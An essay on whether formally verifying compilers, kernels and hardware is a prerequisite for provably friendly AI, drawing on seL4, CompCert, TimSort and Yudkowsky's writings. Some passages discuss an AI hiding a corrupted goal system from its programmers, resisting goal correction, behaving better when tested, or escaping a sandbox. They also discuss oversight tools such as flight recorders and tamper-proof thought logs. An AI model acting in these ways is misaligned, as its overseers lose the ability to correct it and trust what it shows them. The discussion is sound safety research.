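# Is formal verification of the software substrate a prerequisite for provably friendly AI?

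## What it means to verify the software beneath an AI

To formally verify a program, someone writes down exactly what it must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program does it under stated assumptions. Engineers have verified a C compiler and a small operating-system kernel this way, but most software, including most of what AI systems run on, has no such proof. A long-running question in AI safety is whether the software beneath an AI needs one before anyone can trust an argument that the AI is safe.

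Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant, and its designers have put a checking layer between the AI and the valves. The layer compares every pressure the AI requests with a limit of 100 and blocks anything higher. The design is correct, but it has to run as machine code on a chip. If the compiler wrongly deletes the comparison while optimizing the code, or if one bit of memory flips and changes the stored limit from 100 to 228, commands that the design forbids get through. This can happen even though the designers reasoned correctly about safety, because they reasoned about an abstract machine and the real one behaved differently.

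Everything between an AI's design and the physics of the machine is the *software substrate*. From the top down:

- The programming language fixes what each line of source code means, including awkward cases such as a number too big for its storage.
- The compiler translates source code into processor instructions, usually with the help of an assembler, which encodes the instructions as bytes, and a linker, which joins the pieces into one file.
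- The runtime is support code that works alongside a running program, for instance to reclaim memory.
- Libraries are ready-made routines, such as those for sorting lists or multiplying matrices.
- The operating system shares out the processor, memory and devices, and its core, the kernel, stops programs from overwriting one another.
- Firmware starts the machine and controls its devices from below the operating system.
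- The processor design is the plan of the circuits that carry out each instruction.

The trained weights of a neural network are not on this list. They are numbers that the libraries multiply, and a perfectly verified substrate would multiply them correctly whether the weights were good or bad.

### Specification, proof, checker

Verification starts from a *specification*, which usually consists of a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. Verifying a program P means proving that, for every input x, if Pre(x) holds, then Post(x, P(x)) holds. For the checking layer, the postcondition could be that any pressure it passes on is at most 100.

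The proof has to cover every permitted input at once, so it works on the text of the program. *Notes on Structured Programming*, by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, gives a small example. Two numbers satisfy 0 ≤ r < d. The program halves d and then, if d ≤ r, subtracts d from r. The relation 0 ≤ r < d still holds afterwards. Halving d leaves 0 ≤ r < 2d, where d is now the new value. If d ≤ r, the subtraction brings r below d without making it negative. If d > r, the program does nothing more and the relation already holds. These two cases cover every pair of numbers that satisfies the relation at the start, so if a loop repeats these steps, the relation holds after any number of passes. Programmers call such a relation an *invariant*.

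Real proofs have far more steps than anyone can inspect, so a program called a proof assistant helps build them, and a small part of it, the kernel, checks the result. (This kernel is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.) Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, explain how this works in Coq, the proof assistant behind the verified C compiler CompCert. The procedures that search for a proof may be complex and full of bugs, but only the kernel needs to be correct, because it checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step is wrong. The kernel can be very small. John Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, puts the kernel of another proof assistant, HOL Light, at about 400 lines.

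Even a small proof checker can have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite a count of about one critical bug a year in Coq. They think it highly unlikely that a compiler author would accidentally hit one in a way that inspection and testing also missed. Rushby, writing in 2009, knew of no false theorem from a major prover that had come into wider use.

The *trusted base* is what the proof takes for granted. For the verified operating-system kernel seL4, *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of boot code, cache management, hardware that behaves as the formal model predicts, and devices that do not bypass the processor to write to memory. The seL4 developers tell worried readers to focus on these assumptions rather than the proof, and that seems right. Monniaux and Boulmé show how a single false assumption can make a proof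 misleading. They declare to the proof checker Coq that an outside function always returns at least 3, and then link in a function that returns 0. Coq accepts a proof that a certain test always comes out true, but the test comes out false when the program runs. CompCert's own source code contains no assumption of this kind, but Coq would not have prevented one.

### Why testing is not enough, and why verified programs still need it

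Testing means running the program on some inputs and checking the results. Dijkstra illustrated its limits with a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years, even though each multiplication took only tens of microseconds. Testers can therefore try only a sample of inputs, which can reveal bugs but can never prove that none remain.

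Size makes this worse. Dijkstra pointed out in *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of at most about p^N. For a thousand components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that is about 37%, and a substrate has many more than a thousand components.

According to Rushby, random testing that matches real use can measure failure rates down to about one in 10,000. Aircraft makers need a rate of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and he cites a calculation that testing for such a rate could take 114,000 years.

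Testing is still useful after a proof because it exercises the real machine, including the trusted base. For this reason, Rushby wants even fully verified software to be tested thoroughly. The seL4 developers also test code they have already verified, to check whether the specification describes what they meant.

### A sorting program and four places where it can fail

A program meant to sort a list of numbers might have the specification "the output is in order". A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items out of order. The proof is trivial, and any checker will accept it. The specification must also require the output to have the same items as the input.

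Even the requirement that a sorting program's output contain "the same items" as its input must be written carefully. The sorting *Case Study* in the tutorial for F*, a programming language built for verification, notes that a natural version of this requirement is too weak for lists with repeated items. If it means only that every number in one list appears in the other, a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 satisfies it. The specification has to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with every copy included.

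The empty-list program fails because of its *specification*. The proof is valid and the code does what the proof establishes, but nobody wanted that code. More work on compilers or chips would not fix this.

The *design* can also be wrong, meaning that the method does not do what its inventors believed. TimSort is the default sorting method in Python, Java and Android. It cuts a list into ordered stretches, called runs, and keeps a record of their lengths. Its designers meant every run to be longer than the next two together, which would keep the number of runs small and allow a short record. To maintain this, the program checked only the last three runs. De Gouw and de Boer, of the Dutch research institute CWI, tried with colleagues to prove that this check was enough and found that it was not. They built an input that produced too many short runs, which made TimSort overrun its record and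 crash. Checking four runs fixed the fault, and their proof of the corrected version took more than two million inference steps. The code had correctly implemented a flawed design, and it had run on billions of devices before a proof attempt exposed the flaw.

In an *implementation* failure, the idea is sound but the running code departs from it. Many sorting and searching programs find the middle of a list by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained a proof that a search program using this step was correct, but the proof assumed ideal integers, which have no upper limit. A standard machine integer stops at 2^31 − 1, about 2.1 billion. If the two positions are 1.2 billion and 1.5 billion, their sum wraps round to a negative number, and the program looks for an item at a position below zero. Joshua Bloch (2006), in *Extra,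 Extra*, reports that the bug went undetected in the book for two decades and in his own Java library for about nine years, until lists of a billion items became common. The same line breaks mergesort. Bloch's first repair for the language C was also faulty because it relied on an addition whose result the C standard leaves undefined, and he had to correct it in 2008.

Last, the *physical machine* can fail. If a program correctly produces 1, 2, 3 and a cosmic ray then flips one bit of the middle number, memory could hold 1, 66, 3. The theorem about the program is still true, but it assumes working hardware. The seL4 developers concede that their proof can't be used to predict what a machine will do if its memory changes at random.

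Verifying the substrate addresses implementation failures by starting with the lower layers of software. A proof about the sorting program's source code holds for its machine code only if the compiler preserves the meaning of the source, which a verified compiler guarantees. But the compiler and the operating system are also programs, each with a specification, a design and an implementation, so the same kinds of failure can occur at every layer.

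Rushby gives the most specific answer to how much of the danger lies in the substrate. He thinks the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems is software built to the wrong requirements, and he cites aircraft accident reports. Among the hazards to verification itself, he ranks errors in the formal statements first, gaps in coverage second and a faulty prover a distant third. He places the most significant gap usually above the compiler, between the most detailed formally analysed specification and the source code written from it. The substrate is only part of the second hazard. A real machine may break an assumption of the proof, for instance by rounding numbers, and most projects have to trust their platforms because they have been widely used and tested. He bases this ranking on personal experience rather than a count, and he had avionics and reactor controls in mind.

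### What "provably friendly" could mean

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) defined "Friendly AI" as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term covers all such systems, including ones that improve themselves far past the human level. The definition concerns outward behaviour, and Yudkowsky said explicitly that it implies no particular internal mechanism.

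"Provably friendly" is a looser phrase, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Yudkowsky's work, tried to keep its staff from using it. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* distinguishes two meanings people have given it. One is a proof about the AI's internal structure, for example that it keeps its goals whenever it rewrites its own code. The other is a proof about the AI's behaviour in the physical world, in effect that it will not harm people.

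Structural proofs and proofs about effects in the world need very different trusted bases. A structural proof is about an object that programmers can write down completely, and the substrate is most of what separates that object from the running system. A proof about effects in the world needs the same substrate, plus a formal model of the world and a formal definition of harm, which are far larger and messier than a compiler. The structural proof is easier, but it is only evidence of friendliness, because friendliness is by definition a matter of outward behaviour. Someone still has to argue informally that an AI built this way will act well.

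MIRI's essay grants that nobody can reach certainty in either sense, because the formal specification may miss something people care about and the reasoning may contain an error. It also does not expect anyone to verify a whole artificial general intelligence, and a footnote suggests that perhaps only the top control layer could be formally verified. But that layer depends on the same compiler, kernel and chip as everything else, so limiting the proof to it narrows the task less than it seems to.

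### Three readings of "prerequisite"

People who disagree about whether a verified substrate is a prerequisite for safe AI are often answering different questions.

On the *logical* reading, no proof about the running system is complete without formal verification of the software substrate. This is very nearly true by definition, but it is weaker than it sounds, because any unverified layer can go into the trusted base, and the theorem then holds on condition that the layer works. When Klein et al. (2009) announced the seL4 proof, they assumed the correctness of the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware, and added, "we prove everything else." The proof was sound but did not cover the whole machine. Some assumption about physical matter always remains, so no proof about a running system can be strictly complete.

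On the *practical* reading, the claim is that the risk is unacceptably high without a verified substrate. This is an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends on how often low-level faults cause harm, what other protections exist, and how much risk people will accept. Rushby shows how the risk might be calculated using the example of aircraft, where a complex system often does the work while a much simpler monitor checks for danger. If the complex system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is one chance in 10,000 that the monitor is imperfect in any way, the two together fail about once in 100 million demands. On those figures, a modest amount of verification in the right place greatly reduces the risk. But multiplying the figures is valid only if no single fault can affect both systems, and a compiler or processor that both depend on is an obvious possible source of such a fault.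 Rushby generally advises reducing the hazards to a level that matches the accepted risk, without heroic efforts to eliminate them.

On the *ordering* reading, the substrate has to be verified before other safety work. Dijkstra's 1969 paper gives a reason to doubt this. He built programs in levels, each resting on a precise description of the level below, and observed that one can establish the correctness of the upper levels regardless of what later goes underneath. The seL4 developers also started above the lowest layer. They proved the C code first, and later removed the compiler from their list of assumptions on some processors by checking the machine code directly. One kernel doesn't settle the question for AI, but anyone who says the lower layers must come first needs a further reason, such as a point after which nobody will be able to go back and repair them.

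## The case for an AI that survives its programmers' mistakes

A bug in the lower layers matters less if the AI can find and repair it. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky hoped to build such an AI, and he did not ask anyone to verify its code. He expected its programmers to make mistakes, including mistakes about what they wanted, and looked for a design that would recover from them.

The design was for a *seed AI*, which understands its own source code and improves itself by rewriting it. Yudkowsky doubted that the important parts of it could be proved correct. His Law of Pragmatism states that any cognition that has "a provably correct implementation", or that anyone can express fully in mathematics, is "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence".

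He cited the law just after giving a formula for ideal choice. The formula scores each possible outcome by multiplying how far it fulfils each of the AI's goals by how much that goal matters, then adding the results. An action's value is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the AI takes the action with the highest value. The formula is simple, but no computer could work through every possible outcome of a real action. A mind with limited computing power has to build plans piece by piece and use rules of thumb that exploit regularities in the world. Yudkowsky thinks a working mind needs these messy additions, which the formula leaves out.

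The law is about thinking, whereas a compiler only has to preserve a program's meaning, which people can state exactly even when the program is a messy collection of rules of thumb. So someone could fully accept the law and still want a verified compiler to make sure the program runs as written. The case against needing one has to rest on the AI's ability to recover from errors.

### How the AI would catch its own mistakes

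Yudkowsky's example is an AI that is about to drop a refrigerator out of a third-storey window. To hold back, it has to know that heavy objects fall and injure people, and it needs enough computing power to connect these facts with the sidewalk below. It also has to realize that dropping a refrigerator deserves more thought than opening a bottle of Coke. Thinking through every consequence of every idea would cost too much, so he spread the checking over four layers:

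- cheap checks while the AI is still inventing a plan
- checks on the finished plan
- a check for whether an action could have large, irreversible effects, in which case the AI looks further ahead
- a check for whether those effects are bad

He called checking a finished plan an interim solution, because a check afterwards only partly makes up for an AI ignoring a danger while it plans.

He also described how an error could get past all four layers. A million small decisions might each clear one 64-kilobyte block of memory. A check for large effects would stop a single decision to wipe the whole memory, but each of these decisions is too minor to trigger it. Yudkowsky called this problem *autonomic blindness*. He suggested sampling low-level decisions at random to see whether many of them were doing the same thing, or making real-world actions pass through a checkpoint one at a time. He expected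 that no AI able to harm even one person would have the problem, but he did not want to rely on that. A compiler bug would be harder to catch than his example, because the AI never decides to run the faulty instruction.

Yudkowsky claimed more broadly that a general intelligence is "not a formal system that breaks down if a single error occurs". In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so one false axiom can ruin the whole system. A person who notices two conflicting beliefs stops and works out which to drop. Yudkowsky thought an AI could do the same, and that mistakes would even improve it as long as they left its goals intact, because it would dislike the result, trace the cause and fix it. It could also put off a risky action for weeks or years, because unlike people it would not have to keep up with rivals who take risks.

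One of his calculations shows how an AI could unlearn a false belief. Programmers tell the AI, with 98% confidence, that exploring at random pays off about once in a thousand tries. Suppose they are wrong and it never pays off. The AI starts with odds of 49 to 1 that they are right. A try fails with probability 0.999 if they are right and always fails if they are wrong, so each failure multiplies the odds by 0.999. The AI's confidence falls to 10% after 6,086 failures and to 1% after 8,483.

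Mistaken goals are harder to correct than mistaken beliefs, because an AI judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has. Suppose it has three goals and the programmers try to remove the third. If the AI is certain of all three, it resists, because it predicts that the change will leave the third unfulfilled. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat its goals as uncertain hypotheses about what is friendly. The programmers' objection is then evidence that the third goal is wrong, which gives the AI a reason to accept the correction.

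His test of a friendly structure was therefore whether it can overcome its programmers' mistakes. An ordinary goal system can correct its plans as it learns more, and a seed AI can also correct its source code. A structurally friendly AI can also correct its highest goals and the philosophy behind them.

### Would harmless failures come first?

An AI that recovers from most errors could still be ruined by one that nobody notices. Yudkowsky thought that people watching the AI would probably get plenty of warning. He expected them to see about a hundred innocent mistakes before one that made the AI act unfriendly, and several dozen crashes before an error that made it stop wanting to be friendly. He also expected several dozen blatant failures of that catastrophic kind before one that passed unnoticed. If they had never seen an innocent mistake cause a catastrophic failure, he thought they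 could be fairly confident that no such failure had occurred.

If "several dozen" means 36, and catastrophic failures occur independently with an average of 36 obvious ones for every hidden one, the chance that the first failure is hidden is 1 in 37, or about 2.7%. That is low, but still too high for a failure that could be irreversible, and Yudkowsky added in a footnote that the watchers could not relax. He gave no data for the ratios.

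The same disagreement came up in the discussion of *Learning to get things right first time* (2015), a post on a forum about AI safety and software. One commenter expected coding errors to make an AI crash or output nonsense, and thought only something much subtler could make one hostile. Another pointed out that bugs sometimes change a program's behaviour slightly instead of stopping it.

The urn is also a poor model of how programmers work. They fix the failures they see, so after a year most of the obvious bugs are gone and the hidden ones remain. A clean record is then weaker evidence about the bugs that are left. Some bugs also give no early warning, such as Bloch's midpoint bug, which had no effect until lists grew long enough to trigger it.

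Yudkowsky described a case in which his own argument fails. A young self-modifying AI accidentally wipes out its whole goal system, and the programmers don't notice. This happens before the AI is intelligent enough to find the error by scanning its own code, but after it is intelligent enough to hide it. The AI's new goals may give it no reason to repair the damage and a strong reason to look normal. If the AI controls which failures observers see, they can't conclude that it is working properly because they have seen none.

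How likely the nightmare case is depends partly on whether an AI learns to deceive people before it learns to inspect itself, and Yudkowsky had no evidence about that. He used the case mainly to derive precautions. Programmers could make it harder for one error to destroy the goal system, and they could get the AI's help in making later concealment harder while its goals were still sound.

### The flight recorder

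One safeguard against concealment was a *flight recorder*. It requires deterministic hardware, which always produces the same results from the same inputs. Engineers log every input, including keystrokes and changes to the source code, and record its timing to the nearest clock tick. They can then rerun the AI to reconstruct its exact state at any past moment.

A complete rerun would confirm that nothing outside the log had influenced the AI. More importantly, inspectors would have unlimited time to look for the moment when the AI first planned to hide something. The plan would stay hidden only if no existing or future inspection tool could detect it. For this to work fully, the recorder would have to run from the first version of the AI that could read its own source code, and write to storage that neither the AI nor its programmers could alter.

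All this would be expensive. Rerunning the AI from the start takes as much computing as it has used so far, so checking a three-year-old project might take another three years. Stored snapshots would let engineers rerun only the interval between two of them. People would also have to build the inspection tools without the AI's help. Yudkowsky thought that only very large and well-funded projects could afford a flight recorder, and he did not expect his own institute to have one at the start.

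Even where a project could afford a recorder, he judged that the anxiety it removed would be "out of all proportion to the amount of risk reduction". The recorder could show that not even one bit flipped by radiation had disturbed the AI, but he already thought such hidden disasters were rare, so ruling them out would remove little risk. He expected the recorder to appeal most to developers who saw the AI as an adversary. His judgment seems too dismissive given his own nightmare case, because a recorder might still expose the AI after it had started hiding things.

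A rerun also can't catch every low-level fault. It can expose a random bit flip, because the second run will give a different result, but a compiler bug puts the same wrong instruction in both runs, so their results match.

Yudkowsky's "poor man's" version was a subsystem that continually writes a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to a tamper-proof log. It works only if the summary shows any intention to hide something, in a form people recognize, before the AI acts on it.

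### Making mistakes harder to write

Others have tried to deal with human error earlier, in the tools that programmers use, partly because they doubted how far proofs could go. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) quotes a warning by the researcher John Fox that verification relies on an operating environment that will not disturb the software. Transient hardware faults, mismatched versions and connections to other systems can all break that assumption. The post also quotes Bowen and Hinchey, who noted that only about a tenth of CICS, often cited as a major use of formal methods, had received formal treatment. Readers of the post then discussed whether the developers of a Friendly AI would end up relying on better programming environments instead. One suggestion was to build such an environment years ahead and use it for ordinary software first, so that developers could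 discover more kinds of error before starting on the AI.

The idea came from Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wrote the mail server qmail. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007), he describes how he spent years identifying habits that lead to errors and redesigning his tools to remove them. He wanted programming environments to make incorrect software harder to write, whereas most make typical software easier to write.

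Addition is one of Bernstein's examples. He would have the plus sign always give the true sum, and leave the extra typing to the rare programmer who wants large numbers to wrap around. Bloch's midpoint bug could not occur in such a language. A good compiler could keep most additions fast by using the ordinary machine instruction whenever the numbers are small.

The readers of MIRI's post favoured Haskell, a language whose compiler checks the type of every value before the program runs. For instance, a programmer can give raw text and safely quoted text different types, and provide a single function that converts the first to the second. If someone forgets to quote text before putting it into a command, the compiler rejects the program.

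Bernstein's record suggests that good habits and tools can greatly reduce bugs. By his count, qmail 1.03 had 124,540 words of code. He knew of four bugs in the 1.0 releases, and in 2007 he reported that nobody had found a security hole in qmail, despite a reward he had offered since 1997. The rival program Sendmail was less than twice as long, but its release notes listed hundreds of bugs. This is one very skilled programmer's account of his own work, so other teams may not match it. Even at his rate of one known bug per 31,000 words, a system of 100 million words would have about 3,200 bugs.

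For the bugs that remain, Bernstein recommends arranging the program so that most of them can do no harm. Sendmail's code for finding an address in a mail message had a flaw that let attackers take over the whole machine. If the same code ran inside an interpreter that let it read only that message and output only one address, an attacker who took complete control of the code could only choose the address. The attacker could already do that by writing a different address in the message, so the flaw would no longer threaten security. Programmers could then concentrate their most laborious methods on the small amount of code that still has to be right, such as the interpreter.

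### Rehearsing in simulation

*Learning to get things right first time* suggests that people might have only one chance to give an AI good values. As practice, it proposes training programmers to write bug-free code without testing it. One person replied that this is impossible for software of any complexity, because people can't even write complex requirements without errors.

Another commenter argued that engineers already know how to handle problems that allow only one attempt: they build a simulation, where they can try as often as they like. Nobody can test a missile defence against a real nuclear attack, but its designers can improve it in simulated ones. The commenter thought formal verification was about as useful for AI safety as for missile defence, which was "not much use at all", and also wanted to test how an AI acquires values in systems near human level before anyone built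 a stronger one. The post's author agreed that simulation was likely to be important, but saw it as a way to get things right the first time rather than an objection to that aim.

Simulated trials can expose faults in the substrate if engineers run them on the compiler, libraries and chips that they will later use, but the trials cover only the situations that someone thought to include. The analogy with missile defence is also weak in one respect, because the AI in Yudkowsky's nightmare case would behave better because it was being tested, which a missile does not do.

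A third commenter compared preventing every flaw in an AI to predicting where lightning will strike. The commenter argued that it would be more practical to build safeguards, like lightning rods and firebreaks, so that the system still works when something goes wrong.

### Keeping the worst outcomes out of reach

In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, last updated in 2017, Yudkowsky proposed separating an AI's goals from any that could lead to an outcome worse than human extinction. He calls the danger of such an outcome a *hyperexistential risk*. For example, suppose an AI has an exact formula, V, for how good each outcome is by human standards, and multiplies V by a stored weight. Computers usually store the sign of such a number in a single bit. If a cosmic ray flips that bit, the AI pursues −V and seeks whatever people would hate most. Programmers at OpenAI later reversed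 the sign of a model's reward by accident.

An obvious patch is to add a decoy, W, which gives a huge negative score to something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. The AI then maximizes V + W. The scores below are illustrative. In each of the last three columns, the AI picks the outcome with the highest score.

| Outcome | V | W | V + W | −(V + W) | −V + W |
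|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies quickly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People suffer without end | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Everyone dies and the marked paper fills the universe | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | −10,000 |

Without a fault, the AI chooses the outcome in which people flourish. If a fault reverses the whole sum, the AI chooses the marked paper, which is a disaster but no worse than extinction. If the fault reverses V before the program adds W, the AI chooses endless suffering despite the decoy.

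Yudkowsky rejected the patch for a different reason. The AI would realize that nobody would ever fill the universe with this paper unless W made the paper matter, so the easiest way to prevent the event would be to design a successor without W. He considered a decoy event that would sometimes happen anyway, with a penalty small enough that the AI would not devote all its effort to preventing it.

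He preferred a more basic solution: giving an early AI no description of what people find worse than death. It would do limited tasks and avoid any large effect that its operators had not approved. If it learned from examples, people would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". With a flipped sign, the AI might still seek bad outcomes, but it would not have the information to pick out the worst.

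One commenter on Arbital noted that if such an AI had to choose between extinction and something worse, it would not care which happened. Another doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they dislike, because valuing something means preferring it to something else. The second objection looks harder to answer for an AI that learns from people's choices, since many of those choices are between two bad things.

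The proposal only covers outcomes worse than death. Yudkowsky conceded that any AI powerful enough to save the world is a simple change away from one that destroys it. He compared this to a calculator that could show −34 for 17 + 17, an error people can only try to prevent. So for catastrophes no worse than death, the machine's reliability matters as much as it would without the proposal.

### When the repair code fails too

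Error correction is also code, and it can fail together with whatever it is meant to correct. It tends to get little testing because it rarely runs. Bernstein estimated that about half of the thousands of conditional branches in qmail only checked for temporary errors, and he found a bug in this kind of code before the 1.0 release. Users could put an address for failed-delivery reports in a file, and qmail checked whether the file existed. If the file was on a network disk that was briefly unavailable, qmail treated it as missing and would send the reports to the original sender instead. His tests missed this because none of them simulated a failing network disk.

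The AI that unlearns a false belief has the same weakness. It is supposed to multiply the odds that the belief is true by 0.999 after each failure. If a bug makes it divide by 0.999 instead, its confidence rises with every failure, and after 6,086 failures it is more than 99.99% sure of the false belief its programmers mistakenly gave it.

Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI can overcome errors in its source code, or at least those that "don't affect what the system reflectively believes to be its own function", provided it has enough working code to think through its improvements. An AI with a corrupted idea of its own purpose could therefore competently rewrite itself to serve the wrong purpose. He did not say how much working code would be enough, or how programmers could tell that they had it.

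Rushby's caution about faults that a system shares with its monitor also applies to Yudkowsky's layers of checking. Suppose that four layers each miss one harmful error in ten, independently of one another. One error in 10,000 gets past them all. If a fault in the compiler or the memory also disables all four layers at once in one case in a thousand, about 11 errors in 10,000 get through, and the shared fault accounts for 10 of them. A fifth such layer on the same machine would catch only about one of those 11, because the shared fault would disable it too.

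Engineers can reduce this problem without proof by running the checks on a different processor and compiling them with a different compiler. This is harder when an AI rewrites its own code, because it can also change the part that judges each rewrite. Yudkowsky later turned to proof to protect that part.

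## The case for proving each self-modification correct

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates his change of mind to late 2002. He concluded that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have destroyed the world if they had done anything coherent. He had argued carefully for taking the risk, claiming to allow for a fundamental mistake and giving reasons to press on without full knowledge. He now thought the quality of those reasons was irrelevant, because a landmine explodes however good the argument for stepping on it. He thought the only rule that could have saved him was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

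In *Creating Friendly AI* he had settled for estimating that hidden disasters were rare. The new rule is far stricter, but the essay doesn't argue for mathematical proof. A reader made that argument in the comments, using the example of an AI that values cheesecake at 10⁻³ until an overflow, caused by a number too big for its storage, changes the value to 10⁵⁰. The reader thought that only "proof-based programming" could rule this out, and that the assurance would have to extend down to the hardware. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness before they had a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things.

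### Goals that survive a rewrite

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI has to keep an "abstract invariant" fixed while it rewrites its own goal system. Dijkstra's invariants were relations that stay true through every pass of a loop. Here each pass is a rewrite, and the target that the AI steers towards has to stay the same. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to improve itself by deduction, with a probability near 100% that the target would not change. He listed self-modification that is only probabilistic, such as directed evolution, among the ways to wipe out the human species.

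Suppose an AI is about to replace its planning routine with a faster one. If the new routine always returns the same plan as the old one, the theorem is simply that the two outputs are equal for every input. But to become smarter, an AI needs a routine that finds better plans, so the outputs will differ. The theorem then has to be looser. It might state, for example, that the new routine ranks plans by the same goals. Someone has to define "the same goals" precisely enough for a proof checker, and the definition has to cover plans that the old routine could never have found.

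Proving each self-modification correct can preserve a badly defined goal as reliably as a well-defined one. Yudkowsky's list of ways to wipe out humanity also includes flawless deductive self-improvement with an invariant that doesn't do what its programmer thinks. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In 2004, he considered choosing the right invariant the hard part of the problem, and thought that preserving one was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint".

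Yudkowsky later changed his estimate of where the work lay. In an October 2013 discussion between MIRI and some of its critics, he expected about 10% of the work to go into getting the AI's top-level goals right, and 90% into building the rest of the AI so that those goals keep working as it improves itself (transcript in Open Philanthropy, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2014).

### The comparison with chips

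In *Formal Verification of Functional Programs*, a September 2005 message to the mailing list SL4, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2005) wrote that software verification "would seem to be a prerequisite to safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Without it, he said, it is hard to be sure that bugs aren't stopping a supposedly Friendly architecture from being Friendly.

Goertzel had in mind tools for Haskell. One let programmers support a claim about a program with a bare assertion, a set of tests or a formal proof. Another could prove that two parts of a program never interact even though they share memory. He admitted that the speed expected from the second tool was still theoretical, because Haskell had no efficient compiler. He thought verification could proceed alongside AI research if there was enough money for both, and didn't ask for it to come first.

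In a mailing-list message from the same month, part of which MIRI later reprinted, Yudkowsky explained why he valued proof. No known algorithm could prove a processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe, but if people choose the lemmas (intermediate results), a machine can check the whole proof. He valued this because a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the axioms are consistent. He didn't claim that it gives certainty, since no one can prove that the axioms are consistent. He hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could prove its own rewrites correct in this way.

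Yudkowsky (2006) developed the comparison in a chapter later published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). People often told him that Friendly AI was impossible because an AI could edit any goal out of its own code. He replied that an AI would have no motive to do so, just as he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. But an AI could still change its goals by mistake, and he compared this problem to chip making, where a chip may have 155 million transistors and its makers can't patch it after selling it.

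Theorem-proving programs can't verify a whole chip on their own because the number of possible proofs to search grows exponentially. Human mathematicians can find a proof among so many possibilities, but they make mistakes and can't reliably read ten billion steps. So an engineer guides a proof assistant one lemma at a time, and its checker verifies every step. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might combine the mathematician's ability to find a proof with the checker's reliability.

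A standard objection is that no method can decide what an arbitrary program will do, and one of Goertzel's correspondents had raised a version of it on SL4. Yudkowsky gives a good answer in his chapter. Nobody can predict whether an arbitrary system performs multiplication, yet engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they can understand. An AI could likewise reject any rewrite it couldn't prove safe, including many harmless ones.

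In the chapter, Yudkowsky offered proof as "one way" an AI might stay stable, but declined to explore it in detail. He was much firmer in a December 2008 blog post that MIRI quotes. There he described a mind that changes itself only in "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic" ways, and said he could see no other way to aim narrowly enough to create a Friendly AI.

If the proof covers only a narrow gate, this position is compatible with his Law of Pragmatism, which it seems to reverse completely. That law held that anything with a provably correct implementation is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't care what had produced a proof, as long as the proof was valid. Messy rules of thumb could then propose the rewrites while a simple checker approved them. He added that whatever produces the proofs must not be a hostile superintelligence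 that can break out of its sandbox and destroy the rest of the system. An operating system and a processor normally enforce the sandbox, so the gate is only as secure as they are.

### A billion chances to go wrong

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala (2013), in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, asked whether proof was worth the effort. (SI was the Singularity Institute, now MIRI.) They thought a proof of friendliness might be wrong, and they expected any AI that worked in practice to need so many compromises that it would differ greatly from the pure design the proof described. They gave the plan perhaps a 10% chance of achieving complete safety, and preferred a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety, which works out to a 16% chance of success.

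Yudkowsky replied that the 40% was an illusion. He had seen many safety ideas whose inventors thought they had a similar chance of working, and he was sure those ideas had no chance. His main reason was that small risks accumulate when an AI repeatedly rewrites itself.

If each rewrite has an independent probability p of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals survive n rewrites with probability (1 − p)^n, so the total risk of corruption is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

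| Risk per rewrite | Total after a million rewrites | Total after a billion rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.001% | 1% |

A one-in-a-billion risk per rewrite is tolerable over a million rewrites but disastrous over a billion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) refers to a million code changes, while Yudkowsky's reply to Fox and Sotala refers to a billion. Nobody knows which figure is closer. With a billion rewrites, keeping the total risk under 1% requires a risk of about 10⁻¹¹ per rewrite.

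Testing can't establish a failure rate that low. If N trials produce no failures, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Showing a rate of 10⁻¹¹ would therefore take about 300 billion trial rewrites, and the trials would have to resemble the real rewrites. In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky compared reliable testing to drawing from a barrel whose contents never change. After a thousand good draws, he would put the next draw's chance of failing below one in a thousand. But he expected an AI that became superintelligent to face conditions that no earlier trial had included, which is like drawing from a different barrel.

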